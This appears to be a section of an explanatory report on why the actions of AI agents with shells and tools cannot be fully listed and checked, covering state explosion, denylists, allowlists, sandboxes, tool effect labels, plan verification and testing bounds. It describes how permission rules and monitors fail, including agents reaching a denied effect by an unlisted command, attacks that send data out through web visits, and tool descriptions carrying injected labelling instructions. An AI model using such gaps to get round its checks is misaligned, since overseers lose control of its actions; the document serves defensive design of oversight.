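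A breach is still a breach even if it is completely reversed, and reversing it can also break a rule. For example, once the user has revoked the assistant's access, P3 forbids the assistant from sending even an email to cancel a mistaken order, so the deployer has to arrange for a person or a separate program to send that email.

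## Why can a large action space not be listed and checked in full?

Nobody can list and check everything that an agent with a shell and an email account could do. It can take far too many sequences of actions, there is no finite list of the arguments it can pass, and the form of a call often doesn't reveal its effect. For a thermostat with three settings, it is possible to check every action in advance and forbid the harmful ones. Where possible, this is better than trying to undo a breach, which is difficult and sometimes impossible.

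### Too many sequences

An agent that chooses one of 40 tools at each of 20 steps can produce 40<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>32</sup>, sequences of tools, before counting any arguments. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 250,000 times the age of the universe to check them all.

A checker can avoid most of this work because many sequences lead to the same state. Whether an action breaks P3, the ban on sending anything after revocation, depends only on which tool it uses and whether the user has revoked access. With 40 tools and two states, the checker has to check only 80 cases to cover sequences of any length.

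The saving disappears when there are many states. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, describe this "state explosion" as the major problem in model checking. If *n* processes run side by side and each has *m* states, the whole system can have *m*<sup>*n*</sup> states. They suggest that storing each state individually may be adequate for about a million states. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, states. A shop with 100 orders, each either open or cancelled, has about 10<sup>30</sup> states. Computers have more memory now than in 2009, but ten times the memory makes room for only about three more yes-or-no facts.

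To find out whether an agent could ever reach a forbidden state, a program has to solve a planning problem with that state as the goal. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general. No known method solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) recall in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if each action has only two preconditions and two effects.

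One reason is that the shortest route to a state can be very long. Imagine 20 numbered switches, all off. An action can turn on a switch only if every lower-numbered switch is on, and it then turns those lower switches off. Turning on all 20 requires counting in binary, which takes 1,048,575 steps. A checker that looked 1,000 steps ahead would wrongly conclude that this state is unreachable. Long routes exist even when every action has one precondition and one effect. Edelkamp and colleagues found a case with just six facts in which the shortest route takes 39 actions.

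These are worst cases, and real tools seldom behave like a binary counter. Checking one proposed plan is also much easier than checking everything the agent might do. A program can check a list of 20 actions against P3 in 20 steps.

### Arguments without a finite list

There are about 10<sup>143</sup> possible emails of exactly 100 characters, even if they contain only lowercase letters and spaces. Numbers are easier to handle, because a program can treat all totals above a cap alike, as Ray does in the analysis of P2. Free text cannot be grouped this way, because adding the word "not" to an email can turn a promise of a refund into a refusal.

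Arguments that contain program code are even harder to list and check. A shell tool may have only one argument, but that argument can be any program, so the tool can do anything the agent's account can do on the computer. No checker can work out the effect of every program in advance, for the same reason that none can analyse every rule set.

A keyword can't reliably show what an action will do. Database queries that read data usually begin with SELECT, but Waghmare and Sufi (2026) warn in *Can You Undo It?* that this word does not prove a query only reads. A query can also call functions, and their effects depend on the server.

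### When a call does not reveal its effect

An agent that operates a desktop might request a click at position (640, 400). That click closes a window on one screen and confirms a payment on another. A monitor that checks only the request can't distinguish these cases.

Even a tool with a clear name can have different effects from one call to the next. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of attacks on agents, lists the effects of 24 office tools, 14 of which only read data. For five of the other ten, the arguments or the current state determine whether the call affects other people. When an agent reschedules a meeting, for example, the monitor has to look up the participants to see whether any are outsiders.

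Shell commands have the same problem on a larger scale. Claude Code's permission rules compare a command's text with a pattern. According to UT Austin lecture slides, these rules do not limit what a command does once it is running.

An agent can also produce one effect in many ways, which defeats denylists of commands. Suppose there are 20 ways to delete a file and the author of a denylist has a 95% chance of thinking of each. The chance of covering all 20 is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. The agent needs only one method that the author missed, and it may find that method without intending to get around the rule, by trying something else when its first attempt fails. Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that a deny rule for a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

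A longer denylist blocks more harmless work. Almost any program that writes files can destroy a file by overwriting it, so banning all such programs would stop a coding agent from doing its job.

An allowlist avoids the gaps, but someone must spend time and attention approving every legitimate command. In Claude Code, a rule that allows only `git log` means many other git commands still need approval, while a rule that allows all of git includes commands that can destroy work. Some programs exist to run other programs, so allowing one of them also allows whatever it runs. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each command run through such a program. Claude Code also asks for approval when it cannot fully analyse a command, which includes every command longer than 10,000 characters.

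Anthropic also lets deny rules, but not allow rules, match a single argument of a built-in tool, such as the choice of model for a helper agent. Allow rules are excluded because a call with one acceptable argument can still be unsafe.

A sandbox limits effects directly. The University of Vermont explains in its guidance on Claude Code that the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on a shell command and every program it starts, whatever they do. The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, which needs separate permission rules. It also allows both useful and harmful edits in any folder where the agent may write.

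### Narrower tools

A deployer can make the action space smaller by replacing a general tool with narrow ones. Suppose a shop gives its agent the tool `refund(order, amount, reason)`, where the amount is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 500 and the reason is one of four options. There are 2,000 possible calls for each order, and a program could check every one. If the agent issued refunds through a shell instead, it could also do everything else the shell allows.

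Typed arguments also let rules refer to specific values. AWS generates a schema for Cedar from the descriptions of an agent's tools, so a rule can refer to a refund's amount as a number. At PocketOS, a tool that accepted only a domain name could not have deleted a storage volume, because it would have had no argument for specifying the volume.

Narrow tools help only if the deployer removes or confines the general one. Anthropic suggests limiting web access with Claude Code's fetch tool, which can have a list of approved domains. But it adds that this doesn't restrict the network if the agent can still use a shell, since shell commands can reach any address. If the deployer removes the shell, someone has to build a tool for every job, and the agent can't do jobs that nobody foresaw.

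### Sorting tools by effect

A rule set can also be shorter if its rules refer to kinds of effect. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, give every tool in a simulated office and shop one of four labels:

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: computes a result from its arguments | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Do not call it for a value already known |
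| Read: examines data without changing it | Search products | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write: makes a change that someone can correct | Move a calendar event | Read the current data first |
| Destructive: makes a change that nobody can take back | Send an email, place an order | Get the user's confirmation first |

Sending an email counts as destructive because nobody can undo it once the recipients have read it. Sorting 40 tools into four groups reduces the number of 20-step sequences from about 10<sup>32</sup> to about 10<sup>12</sup>. More importantly, the confirmation rule applies to a new tool as soon as the tool has a label.

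Kovalenko and Redchych used these labels to train small models and to check their behaviour automatically. The trained models' learned behaviour of asking for confirmation only partly generalised to new tools. Models that never saw the labels had learned to associate asking with particular tool names. A monitor that enforces the rule avoids this problem because it looks up the label.

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's developer label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or open to the outside world. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that software require the user's confirmation for tools labeled as destructive. But the labels are optional, and nothing enforces them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools from public servers in July 2026. About 26% had none. The destructive label does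 not apply to tools labeled as read-only, so only 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful value for it, and 3.1% were labeled as destructive.

*Can You Undo It?* offers a finer scale with five classes, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for effects such as sending content to outsiders. A call's class can depend on its arguments, and any unrecognised call goes into R4. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 real tools, and put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. Of the 481 tools whose draft classes they could compare with the developers' marks, 118 did not match. Relying on the marks would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the draft classes required.

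The draft classes are uncertain too. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with 75, chose a stricter class for 67 and a looser one for 6. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it, both of which depend on where the tool runs.

A test on recorded runs shows why separating reads from writes is not enough. Waghmare and Sufi examined 29 attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. A monitor that asked for approval of every write would have caught 18. Their own guard, which also asks for approval of any call that could send data out after the agent has read data, unless the destination is approved, would have caught all 29. The other 11 attacks involved visits to web pages, which look like reads but also send a request to an outside server. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have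 asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler monitor.

*POLAR* uses a language model to draft labels that record, for example, which action reverses another and how much is lost in the reversal. The model receives the tool's description with a warning not to trust it, because the description could contain instructions to label the tool as harmless.

### Checking many cases at once

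Some checks cover infinitely many arguments without listing them. The condition `amount <= 10000` divides all amounts into two groups, and every amount in a group gets the same result. A solver can therefore check the groups instead of each amount, which is how Cedar Analysis covers every possible request. This works for numbers, lists and exact matches, but it can't determine whether an email contains personal data.

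Model checkers apply the same idea to states. In the shop with 100 orders, the short statement "order 1 is open" describes half of the 10<sup>30</sup> states. According to Clarke and colleagues, such compact descriptions have made it possible to check many systems with too many states to list.

Another method is *abstraction*, which leaves out details that should not matter. Suppose a plan pays a supplier $300 three times in a day, under the cap of $1,000. A crude model might record only whether the supplier has received any money today. Because this model leaves out the amount already paid, the second payment might exceed the cap, so the checker raises an alarm. Repeating the steps with the real amounts gives totals of $300, $600 and $900, so the alarm is false. The checker can then add the running total to the model and prove that the plan stays under the cap.

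False alarms are harmless errors because a proof of safety in a model applies to the real system as long as the model includes everything that can really happen. If the model leaves out a real effect, such as the loss of PocketOS's backups, the proof does not show that the real system is safe.

A checker also doesn't always need to check every order of the same actions. An agent can read ten files in 3,628,800 orders, but if reading one never affects another and no rule mentions the order, checking one order is enough. To find such cases, Kovalenko and Redchych label each tool with the data it reads and writes. Moving a meeting, for example, affects only that meeting's entry in the calendar. Two calls don't interact if neither writes data that the other reads or writes.

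### Checking parts separately

Two procedures with 1,000 states each can have a million combined states when they run side by side, while checking them one at a time involves only 2,000. SOTERIA's sub-plans save work in a similar way.

Checking each part separately is valid only if the parts don't affect each other in ways their contracts leave out. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 for a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Each booking is within the budget, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight.

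Separate checks would have worked if the deployer had divided the budget beforehand, with at most €900 for the flight and €600 for the hotel. Any two bookings within these limits fit the budget. However, the agent could then no longer combine a €700 flight with an €800 hotel, although the total is within the budget.

Dantas and colleagues list this approach among the most promising for long plans. They also suggest checking only the parts of a plan that could do serious harm, but note that nobody has demonstrated this at scale.

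### Hiding tools that the rules would always deny

Hiding tools, as AWS's gateway does, also makes the action space smaller. Cedar identifies the tools to hide through *partial evaluation*, which means working out as much of a rule as possible before all the facts are known. When the agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway knows who the user is but not what arguments the agent will choose. Suppose the only rule that permits transfers has the condition

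role = accountant ∧ amount ≤ 10,000

For an intern, the first part of the condition is false, so the condition is false whatever the amount, and the gateway leaves the transfer tool off the list. For an accountant, the condition reduces to amount ≤ 10,000. Some transfers would be allowed, so the gateway keeps the tool on the list and checks the amount when the agent makes a call.

In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's view. A rule that denies only some uses of a tool leaves it visible, and Claude Code blocks the matching calls when the model requests them.

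Cutting an agent's tools from 40 to 10 reduces the number of possible 20-step sequences from about 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. But the number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do, because hiding 30 tools may prevent very little if one of the remaining ten is an unrestricted shell.

### How large a plan can be verified?

Dantas and colleagues report that existing systems can verify plans of 5 to 30 actions. They attribute this range to a single case study, so it indicates what researchers have tried and may not be a hard limit. None of the studies they reviewed applied model checking to tasks as long as those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. The more recent SOTERIA does not extend the range on airline tasks, where its typical plan had 8 to 11 states.

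AgentProof can check a graph of 5,000 steps because it ignores the arguments of calls and the conditions on branches. This simplifies the check, so the result does not contradict these figures.

The problem is harder when several agents work together, because a checker may need to know what a group of them could bring about by cooperating. Dantas and colleagues point out that this question is undecidable in a standard logic for such problems if the agents remember everything but can't observe one another's state. The two studies of multiple agents in their review avoided the question by treating the whole system as a single automaton.

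A monitor can handle much longer runs because it examines only the action the agent has just requested, but unlike a plan checker, it does not check later actions in advance.

### What testing can add

Testing can estimate how often an agent commits breaches even if nobody can list its actions. If the breach rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no breach in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *n* = 3,000, this chance is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. A deployer who sees no breach in 3,000 runs can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.1%. At that rate, 10,000 runs would still contain about 10 breaches on average.

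Showing that breaches occur in at most a fraction *p* of runs takes roughly 3/*p* clean runs, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million. A single breach in 3,000 runs would raise the bound from about 0.1% to about 0.16%. The calculation assumes that the tester notices every breach. If a judge detects only 83% of breaches, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a bound of about 0.12%.

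A bound from 3,000 runs is informative despite the 10<sup>32</sup> possible sequences because it concerns the sequences that the agent tends to produce, and most of the others almost never occur. For the same reason, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. Running 30 tasks 100 times each reveals little about a 31st task, and a new model or tool requires new tests. An attacker can also create the rare situations in which the agent fails.

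Waghmare and Sufi's program passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from those rules. Such a test provides little evidence about whether the rules are right.

Testing the tools was more informative. Waghmare and Sufi had put the tool `git_commit`, which records changes to code, in R1, the class for changes that the agent can reverse exactly. They ran it on test data and then reversed it with the documented command, but the command did not fully restore the earlier state if the agent had been partway through merging two versions of the code. One such failure disproves the claim that the documented command always works, and the deployer can then write a stricter rule for commits during a merge.
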